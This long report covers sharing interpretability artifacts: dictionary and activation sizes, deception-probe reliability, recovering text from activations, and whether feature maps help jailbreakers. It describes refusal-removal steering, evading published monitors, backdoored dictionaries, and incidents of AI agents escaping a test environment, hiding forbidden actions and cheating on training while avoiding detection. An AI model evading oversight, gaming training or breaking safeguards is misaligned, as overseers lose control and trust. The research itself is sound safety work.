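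Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than faults in dictionaries. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read its written reasoning may miss more. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

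Anthropic was still working on SAEs in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a Fellows project on turn-averaged SAEs. Judging by their name, these summarise a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token. The project at least partly addresses the worry that dictionaries draw attention away from behaviour that develops over a conversation. In May, when it published natural language autoencoders, Anthropic said it had learned a great deal from SAEs and attribution graphs, but that their output was still complicated and needed interpreting.

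These changes are good evidence against a strong form of lock-in. The two laboratories that did most to popularise dictionaries both moved on within about two years of their largest investments in them. People who built the shared tests also helped lead the move away from dictionaries. Curt Tigges, the first author of Goodfire's neuron paper, also co-wrote SAEBench. Zhengxuan Wu and Aryaman Arora created AXBENCH, which found that simple baselines beat SAEs, and then showed that neurons could do a similar job. Common benchmarks made it easier for them to see that dictionaries were falling short.

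But common tools are more likely to narrow research by students and small university groups than research at large laboratories. Google DeepMind and Anthropic can build whatever tools they need, so s is small for them. It is much larger for a student or a small group, who may only be able to do research that a free suite, a website and a set of tutorials support. The laboratories' changes of course are therefore weak evidence about whether smaller groups are stuck.

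By Cammarata's account, researchers turned to dictionaries largely because of a few early examples of tangled neurons, and it took years for anyone to recheck the most famous ones. He had published some of these examples himself and believed the findings too. That belief came before dictionaries, so they can't have caused it, but as more dictionaries became available, people had less reason to question it. Some researchers kept studying neurons throughout, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge.

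Neuron methods may be easier for small groups to adopt than dictionaries were, because the only large download they need is the model. This is why inneratom-ai could test 23 models from several families. A similar study with SAEs would have required either models that already had them or the money to train new ones.

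## What sharing probes and activation datasets adds and exposes

Dictionaries, probes and neuron descriptions are all made from activations, but researchers publish the activations themselves far less often. Activations take up much more space and can reveal the text that produced them. Probes are small enough to share easily, but they often fail on data unlike their training examples.

### The size of a dictionary and of the activations behind it

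A dictionary for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, might have 65,536 features. Each feature has 4,096 numbers in the encoder and another 4,096 in the decoder. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the two matrices take up

2 × 65,536 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.1 GB

Over the 0.5 billion training tokens that Alibaba Cloud reports for Qwen-Scope, the activations of a single layer take up

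500,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 TB

The activation dataset is about 3,800 times the size of the dictionary. Both sizes are proportional to the activation length, 4,096, so it cancels out and the ratio is T/(2M), where T is the number of training tokens and M is the number of features. The ratio grows with the amount of training text, regardless of model size.

The text is smaller still, at 2 GB for 0.5 billion tokens of four bytes each. Anyone with the text and the model can recompute the activations, so a laboratory that published the activations would distribute 2,000 times as much data without adding information.

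Activation datasets for training probes can be much smaller. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four open-weight models, using about 5,000 labelled transcripts for each. They averaged the activations over each reply, which leaves one list of numbers per layer for each transcript. For one layer, 5,000 lists of 4,096 numbers would fit in 41 MB. Such a dataset is easy to share, and users don't have to run a large model thousands of times.

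### Recomputing activations or borrowing a model

The usual alternative to publishing activations is to publish the text and the code. Kroonen AI (2026) did roughly this for one layer in *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*. The release includes the dictionary's weights, the training settings and the name of the public text collection, but not the activations, which the company saved to disk in chunks of about 14 GB during training.

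Kroonen AI collected activations at about 5,440 tokens per second on one consumer graphics card. At 8,192 bytes per token, that is 45 MB per second, about the speed of a 360-megabit-per-second internet connection. Collecting the full 0.5 billion tokens at this rate would take about 26 hours. For a model of this size, downloading activations may be no faster than recomputing them.

Few groups can run very large models. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, which requires many GPUs spread over several machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) service keeps large open-weight models loaded for many researchers to share, and they access it through a Python library called nnsight.

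In the system described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a researcher writes ordinary code that reads or changes activations at chosen points in a model. The nnsight library records this code as a graph of operations, without running it, and sends the graph to the server. The server inserts the operations into the model's computation, runs both together, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in a Llama model to a high value, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

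Remote access also avoids most of the storage problem, because a researcher can send a probe with the request and get back only its scores. At two bytes per token, the scores for 0.5 billion tokens take up 1 GB, compared with 4.1 TB for the activations.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service because interpretability research was not keeping up with advances in models. In their survey, 61% of papers published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although much better open-weight models were available.

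The drawback is that researchers depend on the host. If the host retires a model or replaces it with a slightly different version, nobody can repeat the experiment there. Researchers also have to send their text to the host, which may rule out using medical records or private messages.

A company could offer the same kind of access to a closed model, but Goyal and colleagues note that companies resist this to protect trade secrets and private information. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't query the main model involved.

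Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that limited access may be enough for some audits. They measured lie detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Access to the layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company that exposed only the layer nearest the output could therefore give lie-detection auditors most of the benefit. That would help less in catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one question as its response to another, because in their tests of such cheating, which used small classifiers, the layer nearest the input also helped.

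### What a probe needs in order to be reusable

A linear probe for activations of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 numbers, or about 8 KB. To use one properly, a person also needs to know the exact model version, the layer, which tokens to read, how to combine their scores and what score counts as a detection. They need labelled data to check that the probe works.

The probe from the earlier toy example, with w = (1, −1) and b = −1, shows why the choice of tokens matters. Suppose a reply has two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (1, 1). Their scores before conversion to probabilities are 1 and −1. If the user reads only the last token, the probe gives a 0.27 probability of deception. If they average the two scores, it gives 0.50, and if they take the higher one, it gives 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, only the last method flags the reply. Researchers use all three methods, so a user who guesses can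 easily pick the wrong one.

The training prompts matter even more. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes for Gemma 2 9B with different settings. Each probe learned to distinguish activations recorded when the model was instructed to be honest from those recorded when it was instructed to deceive, with the same facts in both cases. The wording of these instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer, 2.5% for the choice of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens.

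These percentages are small, but Natarajan and colleagues trained a new probe for every layer they tried. A finished probe, like a dictionary, is tied to one layer, so a release still needs to state which one.

A mistake in setting a probe's threshold can change its headline result. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a deception probe, now often called the Apollo probe. It caught 96% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test, with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold differently from how the paper described it. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

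The paper's method averages the scores within each harmless reply and then picks a threshold that only 1% of replies exceed. The code instead pooled tokens from all replies. Pooling can set the threshold too low if short replies have high scores. For example, suppose 97 harmless replies each have 200 tokens that all score 1, and three each have 5 tokens that all score 3. Only 15 of the 19,415 tokens score above 1, so the pooled method puts the threshold at 1. But three of the 100 replies exceed it, which is three times the intended false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could find the discrepancy because the code was public.

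Even a correctly chosen threshold may not suit new data. Reflection AI, an AI company, set the threshold of its cyber misuse monitor to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor then flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in an outside collection of coding work, but almost 10% of harmless conversations from one data supplier. A new user therefore has to reset the threshold on their own data.

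Labels need checking as well. Cooney and colleagues had a language model review part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In this part, a model under pressure not to help with harm gives a different answer from its usual one. The reviewing model disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only (1 + 0.66 − 0.13)/2, or about 0.77. People who download a probe without its labelled data can't discover problems like this.

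### How deception probes do on unfamiliar lies

Cooney and colleagues also ran a careful test of whether deception probes work outside the conditions they were trained for. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, so they needed models whose beliefs they could check. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version assumes the user is a woman and chooses feminine word endings when translating into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. They kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

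They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. When the original Qwen models lied because a prompt told them to, probes made with the Apollo recipe scored 0.85. On the models trained to lie, they scored 0.52. A new kind of probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

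Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The Apollo probe's AUROC on the trained liars was 0.75, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest reply about three times in four. If the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. That is better than 0.52, but far too low to support a confident claim that a model is honest.

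Other 2026 studies found similar drops with other models and kinds of lies. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The table compares the AUROC of probes trained on the kind of lie they were tested on with that of probes trained on something else.

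| Study | Models | Trained on the same kind of lie | Trained on something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Four, from 24 to 72 billion parameters | 0.99 on average | 0.67 on average |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | At least 0.99 on nine of ten datasets | 0.69 on average, 0.37 at worst |

Goyal and colleagues' lowest scores, close to 0.5, were on the part of Liars' Bench with the doubtful labels. Wrong labels might explain some of that failure, but not all of it, because a perfect detector could still score about 0.77.

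Probes do much better when only the topic changes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, identified lies about science or history with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer. However, all the lies followed the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly for shortcuts of this kind. They rebuilt eight earlier probes from their published recipes. In one test, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. Nearly all the probes scored below chance on Llama 3.3 70B, because they treated the answer that broke the rule as the lie. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies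 lying in their training data.

The researchers then trained a probe on data that included cases with instructions to give a false answer. This probe passed the test and did best on a separate set of 8,916 replies from models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The researchers warn that it may rely on other shortcuts they haven't found.

Their role-playing test also depends on what counts as a lie. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when acting as an ordinary assistant. But a user who asks the model to play a flat-earther isn't deceived when it says the Earth is flat, so a probe that doesn't flag this may be right for that user's purposes. A released probe should come with the definition its labels follow.

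All of these studies trained their probes on the model under test. If a probe downloaded for one model were used on a retrained copy, both the model and the lies would differ from those it was trained on. This makes the training recipe and labelled transcripts more valuable to share than the trained probe's weights. Yoo and Skapars's results support this, because a probe trained on the right examples did well with the same activations. The activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction. Cooney and colleagues released their datasets, the models they trained to lie and their detectors, so other groups can retrain the detectors as well as reuse them.

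### Recovering text from activations

An activation dataset can reveal the text it was made from, even if the publisher removes that text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same last-token activation in a standard language model. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no matching activations.

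Their method recovers text from left to right, because each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three words, and as the first word of a text, "yes" produces the activation (3, 1), "no" produces (1, 3) and "maybe" produces (2, 2). Someone who sees that the first stored activation is (3, 1) knows the text starts with "yes". They then run the model on "yes" followed by each of the three words, and compare the results with the second stored activation to find the second word. Repeating this for each later activation recovers the whole text.

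Rounding the activations gives little protection. In the example, the nearest other activations to (3, 1) are about 1.41 away, so any error below 0.7 still leads to the right word. In experiments, the method recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2's activations, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. It also worked on heavily compressed versions of two larger models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it took about nine minutes to recover ten tokens.

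At that speed, one GPU would take about an hour and a half to recover a 100-token message and nearly 900 years to recover the 0.5 billion tokens in the storage example. The immediate risk is therefore to particular passages that someone has a reason to recover, though faster methods would put more of the data at risk.

The method requires the same model and the activations of every token at one layer. Recovering a long prompt from its last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on last-layer activations, likewise reports that the activations contain all the information and that the difficulty is computational. Averaging activations over a reply blocks the method, but an average may still reveal what the text was about.

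Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's exact words, and should have the data-protection duties that come with them. Regulators haven't settled this. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model's parameters aren't personal data, but it didn't consider activations. The technical argument is strong where the text can be recovered, and it applies equally to licensed text. If a licence forbids a laboratory from republishing a book, publishing activations from which others can reconstruct it is at best a serious legal risk.

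Laboratories have a reason to withhold activations even when storage is cheap, because others could recover the original text from them. If Google DeepMind and the Qwen team published all the activations used to train their main dictionaries, they would come close to publishing their private training text. A dictionary is safer in this respect because it doesn't contain the separate record for each token that the recovery method needs.

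Privacy also limits what data a laboratory can release with a probe. More than half of the 52,387 conversations used to train Reflection AI's monitor came from deployed systems. Such conversations would help anyone who wants to check or retrain a monitor, but they may include things that users meant to keep private. Releasing only the activations wouldn't solve this problem. A laboratory could release synthetic conversations instead, but Alfano and colleagues found that their monitor missed more harmful conversations in deployment data than in synthetic data.

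### Publishing a monitor that guards a live system

Researchers can usually publish a probe made for academic experiments without putting anyone at risk. Publishing a probe that monitors a live service is riskier, because it shows the people being monitored what the probe detects. If they can also run the model, they can test messages against the probe in private, as with a shared dictionary. Even if the model is closed, any labelled examples published with the probe would show them where the company sets the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable messages.

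Companies can describe a monitor without releasing everything needed to copy it. Google DeepMind has deployed misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the designs they tried and reports that existing probes performed badly when inputs became much longer. Other developers can apply this finding to their own models without Google's probe weights or threshold. Alfano and colleagues also report how their monitor performs, but it enforces one policy on one model, and they leave open whether it would transfer to other deployed systems. The weights of a live monitor are therefore less useful to other developers than the lessons from building it, but they may be very useful to someone trying to avoid detection.

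Keeping a monitor secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in it. The error in the Apollo probe's threshold might have gone unnoticed if its code had been private. A company could publish its training code and the results of a similar probe trained on public data, and let auditors test the deployed probe confidentially. The public probe might resemble the deployed one closely enough to reveal something about it, so the company would have to check how similar their scores are before releasing the public one.

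## Whether open feature maps help attackers

A live monitor is risky to publish because it shows people what to avoid. A dictionary raises a different worry, that attackers could use its features to stop a model from refusing. The harm from a release depends on its marginal uplift, meaning what attackers gain from the dictionary beyond what they could do without it. For success rates, this is

U = p₁ − p₀

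where p₀ is the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get a model to answer using every other method, and p₁ is the share once the dictionary is added.

Suppose other methods work on 80% of requests and steering with the dictionary works on 60%. If steering works only on requests where the other methods also work, U is zero. If the two approaches succeed independently, at least one works on 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92% of requests, and U is 12 percentage points. Reporting 60% as the effect of the release would overstate it in both cases.

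Even when U is zero for an expert, a dictionary might save time or let a beginner succeed.

### Four kinds of access

Anyone who can steer a model already has its weights or uses a service that exposes its internals, so they have other ways to change what the model does.

| Access to the model | Ways to weaken safeguards without a public dictionary | What a public dictionary could add |
|---|---|---|
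| Open weights, no public dictionary | Retraining, steering with home-made directions, jailbreak prompts | Nothing, because none exists |
| Open weights, public dictionary | The same | Ready-made directions with labels |
| Hosted service that offers steering | Jailbreak prompts, and whatever steering the service allows | A guide to the features, if the service uses the same dictionary |
| Closed model, text only | Jailbreak prompts | No direct control, but perhaps ideas for wording |

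In the first two cases, a prohibition in the release terms, such as the Qwen team's, doesn't change what a person can technically do.

### What attackers can do with open weights alone

Safeguards on open-weight models can fail even when nobody is attacking them. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) gave three models extra safety training, which cut the average success rate of one well-known jailbreak to 3%. The rate rose to 44% after they fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions.

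Deliberate attacks don't need a dictionary either. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of several open-weight models, using that model's own activations. When they removed these directions, a safety classifier flagged 53% of replies to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 6% to 8% for the unaltered models.

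In a 2025 audit of eight open-weight models, *Breaking Bad* (Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tried two steering methods that don't use SAEs. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered. The last column subtracts the higher count from 100, which is the most a dictionary could add to these two methods.

| Model | Method A | Method B | Room left for a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
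| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% | 14 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed) | 91% | 83% | 9 points |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94% | 76% | 6 points |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0% | 0% | 100 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2% | 59% | 41 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 82% | 18 points |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% | 33 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% | 45 points |

The results vary too much for a single value of p₀ to fit all open models. They also vary between methods on the same model, so a low score may only mean that the method didn't suit that model. Both methods failed on GPT-oss-120B, which either refused or produced gibberish. If a dictionary helped attackers much on any model, it would be on one like this, though the audit didn't try retraining it, and a dictionary might add much less once retraining is an option.

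These percentages measure compliance, not harm. One of the audit's examples of a compliant reply, from the smallest Qwen model, is useless advice on counterfeiting. A small increase in compliance from a very capable model could matter more than a large increase from a model that knows little.

### Random directions and harmless-looking features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) compared steering models with SAE features to steering them with random directions, which carry no information about the model. They tested open-weight models from several families and measured how often the steered models complied with a public set of 100 harmful requests. Another model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe.

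In the revised version of the paper, from February 2026, steering with random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. Steering with SAE features that had harmless labels had a similar effect. In a like-for-like test on a single request, compliance was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with SAE features than with random directions. On the full set of requests, both averaged 4.6%, though the two tests steered different layers. The first version, from September 2025, reported 2% to 27% for random directions and a further 2 to 4 points for SAE features.

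This lowers the estimate of how much a feature map helps attackers. Features did slightly better than random numbers or no better, but they should do far better if attackers needed to know a model's features to break its safeguards. The most damaging single feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, whereas the better method in the audit, which used no dictionary, got Llama 3.1 8B to answer 86% of requests. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and judges.

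The experiment doesn't settle the question, because it tested randomly chosen features and an attacker would search the labels. The features also came from Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, and the company had already removed the ones it considered harmful. An unfiltered dictionary might contain features more useful to an attacker. A better test would compare the features an attacker would pick with the best direction the same attacker could compute without the dictionary.

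When Goodfire released its dictionaries, it wrote that it didn't believe open SAEs for the leading open models of the time meaningfully affected risks. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but later evidence mostly supports it for models like Llama 3.1 8B.

### Why steering is unsafe anyway

The same experiments suggest that steering can make a model unsafe even when the person doing it has good intentions. Of 1,000 SAE features tested, 817 could make a model comply with at least some harmful requests. One of the most damaging represented brand identity, which a company might reasonably use to adjust its writing style.

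In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness or flattery, using directions made without a dictionary. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were typically under 15 points. The researchers attribute these effects to overlap between the steering direction and the model's refusal direction, which explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

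In the toy model, suppose refusal lies along r = (0, 1) and a direction for a cheerful tone is v = (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine similarity is −0.6, so adding v makes the text more cheerful and weakens refusal. Removing the part of v that lies along r leaves (0.8, 0), which changes the tone without affecting refusal. Li and colleagues tested a correction of this kind and found that it consistently reduced the effect on safety but didn't eliminate it.

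Random directions may do damage because a hard push in any direction takes the model's activations outside the range that its safety training covered. Overlap with the refusal direction probably doesn't explain the damage, because a random direction in a real model is almost at right angles to the refusal direction.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports the same problem with directions learned from entirely harmless data, including directions meant to make a model follow a file format. When combined with attacks that adapt to the model, steering with these directions raised attack success rates to as much as 99%. The paper recommends that safety audits test models with steering switched on. This is sensible for any company that steers a product, whether its directions come from a public dictionary or its own data.

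### How much searching the labels save

A labelled map could still reduce an attacker's work, but probably by less than it seems, because clear labels only weakly predict which features steer well. Attackers would have to test the features they found, and they can find candidates without labels. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, identified several features that affect refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini by examining a single reply. They were trying to strengthen refusal and had trained the SAE themselves.

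A dictionary's weights contain some information about how its features will behave. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that features with many near neighbours in the dictionary tend to need a smaller push to change how often a model refuses. The rank correlation between crowding and the size of the push was −0.55 at best, for Gemma 2 9B, and about half that or less for Llama 3.1 8B. This could help someone decide which features to try first, but it hardly predicted how large a push each would need. They tested only features that strengthen refusal and didn't measure side effects, so it's unclear whether the pattern would save an attacker time.

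Someone who can't write code may benefit more from a convenient browser tool, such as Neuronpedia's, than from feature labels. But a skilled person can retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests and share the altered copy, which others can then use without any skill. A dictionary therefore makes misuse easier only if using it is easier than downloading such a copy.

### Hosted steering and closed models

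The risk is different for a hosted steering service, because its customers may have no other access to the model's internals. When Goodfire opened one in December 2024, it filtered out features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, monitored users' inputs and the model's outputs, and let safety researchers apply for access to the filtered features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the service with the brand identity feature, and the hosted Llama model complied with two harmful requests that they chose as examples. In one reply it said that it wouldn't write a scam email and then wrote one, and in the other it presented its instructions as fiction. Two examples don't give a failure rate, but they do show that removing features with alarming labels would leave some that can break the safeguards. Testing the remaining features on a few harmful requests wouldn't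 catch them all, because a feature that broke the safeguards on one kind of request often didn't on others.

After the company published its dictionaries in January 2025, anyone could use the same features on their own computer, where the company couldn't monitor replies or block accounts. But the Llama weights were already public, so those users could have avoided the service's safeguards without the dictionaries.

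Uplift could be much larger if a company offered steering on a closed model, but most of it would come from the access, and the dictionary might add little. Korznikov and colleagues built an attack from random directions alone, without weights or a dictionary, that on average quadrupled compliance compared with ordinary random steering. On one model, compliance rose from 6% to 63%. A service that accepts any direction is therefore vulnerable even if it keeps every label secret. Offering only a fixed list of features blocks this attack, but the service still has to deal with features like brand identity.

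A dictionary gives no direct control over a closed model that accepts only text. Armstrong and colleagues transferred refusal directions between 11 models of very different sizes, but their method needs the receiving model's activations, and anyone who has those can find the direction there without borrowing one. Removing a transferred direction led the classifier to flag 33% to 54% of replies, depending on how the two models were matched, compared with 53% for the model's own direction. The researchers didn't test SAE features.

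An attacker could also study an open model's features for ideas on how to word jailbreaks, then try those jailbreaks on a closed model. None of these experiments measured whether this works better than writing jailbreaks without a dictionary.

### Using the same features to strengthen refusal

Defenders can amplify the refusal features that attackers would suppress. O'Brien and colleagues did this in Phi-3 Mini at two strengths and compared the results with those from a written instruction to consider safety before answering. The multi-turn column shows how often an attacker succeeded over a longer conversation.

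| Defence | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 6% | 56% | 69% |
| Written instruction | 70% | 18% | 29% | 68% |
| Milder steering | 91% | 41% | 43% | 59% |
| Stronger steering | 96% | 68% | 33% | 36% |

The stronger setting made the model much less helpful and nearly halved its score on questions unrelated to safety. If a service received 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, stronger steering would refuse about 38 more harmful requests and about 6,200 more harmless ones at the rates in the table. It would refuse fewer harmless requests in ordinary traffic, because the benchmark includes many safe requests that resemble attacks. Even so, few companies would choose stronger steering when a written instruction costs almost nothing and worked better against longer attacks.

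Later research has steered models toward refusal with less loss of general ability. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suppressed features that support a harmful answer while strengthening ones for refusal. The test used a small Qwen3.5 model without chat training and 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. Harmful replies fell from 90% to 26%, and the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 50.0% to 45.4%. Steering only on prompts that looked risky avoided almost all of this loss, with a score of 49.9% and harmful replies at 27%. However, a model with proper safety training would have given far fewer harmful replies to begin with.

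Guan and colleagues compared ordinary safety training with steering methods that don't use SAEs. Against the same jailbreak, safety training cut the success rate from 41% to 3%, while the best steering method cut it only to 31%. Internal signals were more useful for detection than for steering. After harmless fine-tuning had weakened one model's safety training, a probe that blocked suspicious replies cut the average jailbreak success rate from 50% to 4%, with few extra refusals.

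O'Brien et al. and Ding et al. trained their own SAEs, so these gains aren't evidence that a public release helps defenders either. Defensive steering also protects only models that the defender runs, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

### Tampered dictionaries

Attackers can also target the people who use a dictionary. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a tampered dictionary can change the behaviour of an unmodified model while several standard quality scores shift little. Users face this risk when they run the dictionary as part of the model, but not when they browse its labels on a website.

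As with any downloaded software, users should get dictionaries from a source they trust and check each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A hash helps only if it comes from somewhere the attacker can't also edit, so publishers should sign their releases. Users have to check the hash before libraries such as SAELens convert the dictionary to a common format, because the conversion changes the hash.

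These checks confirm who published a file, but they can't show that the publisher was honest or careful. Ahlers and colleagues therefore also recommend running the model with the dictionary on many kinds of prompt, and comparing the results with those from the model alone and from the model with a trusted dictionary. They didn't test any of these defences. Behavioural tests could miss a change that appears only in rare circumstances, but they would catch accidental damage, which some dictionaries published in good faith cause.

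Open release makes some of this easier. If many people hold the original file, a substituted copy is easier to spot.

### What would show real uplift

A convincing test would give two groups, each including beginners and experts, the same open-weight model, time limit and access to every other attack method, but give only one group a labelled dictionary. If experts succeed on 90% of requests in both groups, but beginners succeed on 60% with the dictionary and 20% without it, the dictionary adds 40 percentage points to beginners' success rate and nothing to experts'. The test should also record how long people take, and independent judges should decide whether the answers would help someone cause harm. The organisers could run the test in private and publish only the outcomes.

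The test would need to be fairly large. If one group succeeds on 85% of requests and the other on 80%, each group needs about 460 requests for that gap to reach two standard errors, even if the requests are independent. With the 100 requests that many of these studies use, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

If someone used a dictionary to break a model that had resisted all other methods, that would also be strong evidence of uplift. So would tracing real harm to a published dictionary and showing that the attacker had failed without it.

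None of the studies described here documents real-world misuse of a published dictionary, but they are all laboratory experiments, including the test of Goodfire's service, and weren't designed to look for incidents. Misuse would also be hard to detect. A person can steer an open model on their own computer without leaving a record, and investigators who found the resulting text would struggle to tell whether its author had steered the model, retrained it or used a jailbreak prompt.

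## Who pays for releases, who withholds and on what terms

Whoever trains a dictionary decides whether to publish it, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a laboratory has already trained a dictionary for its own research. Testing the labels, writing documentation and getting legal approval for release would cost 10. The laboratory expects to get 5 back in reputation, job applicants and bug reports, while outside researchers would gain 80. Publishing would produce a net gain of 75 overall, but the laboratory would lose 5, so it withholds the dictionary. A funder could change that decision by offering the laboratory slightly more than 5.

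Publishers benefit from releases in different ways, depending on their other work. Alibaba and Google want people to build on Qwen and Gemma, so free tools and free outside research on those models help them. A start-up can use a free dictionary to advertise its services, but risks giving away something customers would have paid for. Universities and independent researchers gain the most from other people's releases, but have less reason to make their own, because cleaning up the files takes months they could spend on a paper.

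### Open models for outsiders, production models for staff

A laboratory has more to lose by releasing a dictionary for a model it sells access to. The large laboratories have mostly published artifacts for open-weight models and withheld those for the models they sell.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (June 2024) announced a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. OpenAI released its code and a full suite of dictionaries for its 2019 model GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 it released only a website showing passages that activate each feature. The announcement doesn't explain the difference. Without the model and the dictionary, outsiders couldn't check one of its main findings, that running GPT-4 on the dictionary's reconstructions made it perform like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

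Anthropic had done something similar two weeks earlier. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Some features relate to deception, computer security flaws and biological weapons. Readers can browse examples, but Anthropic didn't publish the dictionaries. The paper calls the model proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and gives this as the reason for leaving out the model's size and the units on some graphs.

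That explanation doesn't mention the dictionaries, but publishing them would have revealed some of what Anthropic wanted to hide. Each feature direction has one number for every value in the model's activations, so anyone with the file could count how many values there are. The labels might also give competitors hints about the training data.

Safety is a less convincing reason to withhold a dictionary on its own, because nobody can use it to steer Claude without access to Claude's activations. Publishing only the dictionary also wouldn't help honest researchers much, because the main thing they lack is access to the model.

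Anthropic has since released tools for other developers' models. It demonstrated its open circuit-tracing library on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, which are far smaller than its own models. It also published natural language autoencoders for open models while using the method on Claude internally. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and that the descriptions of its activations showed it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's findings on Claude, although they can try the method on Gemma.

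As a result, outside researchers mostly study weaker models than the ones whose failures would matter most. This is a bigger problem for research on behaviour than for research on methods. A new way of training dictionaries that works on several open models of different sizes will probably work on a closed one too. But a weak model may never detect that it is being tested, or may be unable to plan a deception without writing the plan down, so studying it could miss a danger that exists in a stronger model.

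### Goodfire's free files and paid services

Goodfire is the clearest example of a company that both sells interpretability and gives some of it away. It began in September 2024 with a preview, described in its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, that let people steer Llama 3 8B through a chat window. The company filtered out many of the features it considered harmful, but safety researchers could email to ask for access to them. In December it opened a hosted service, Ember, with similar restrictions.

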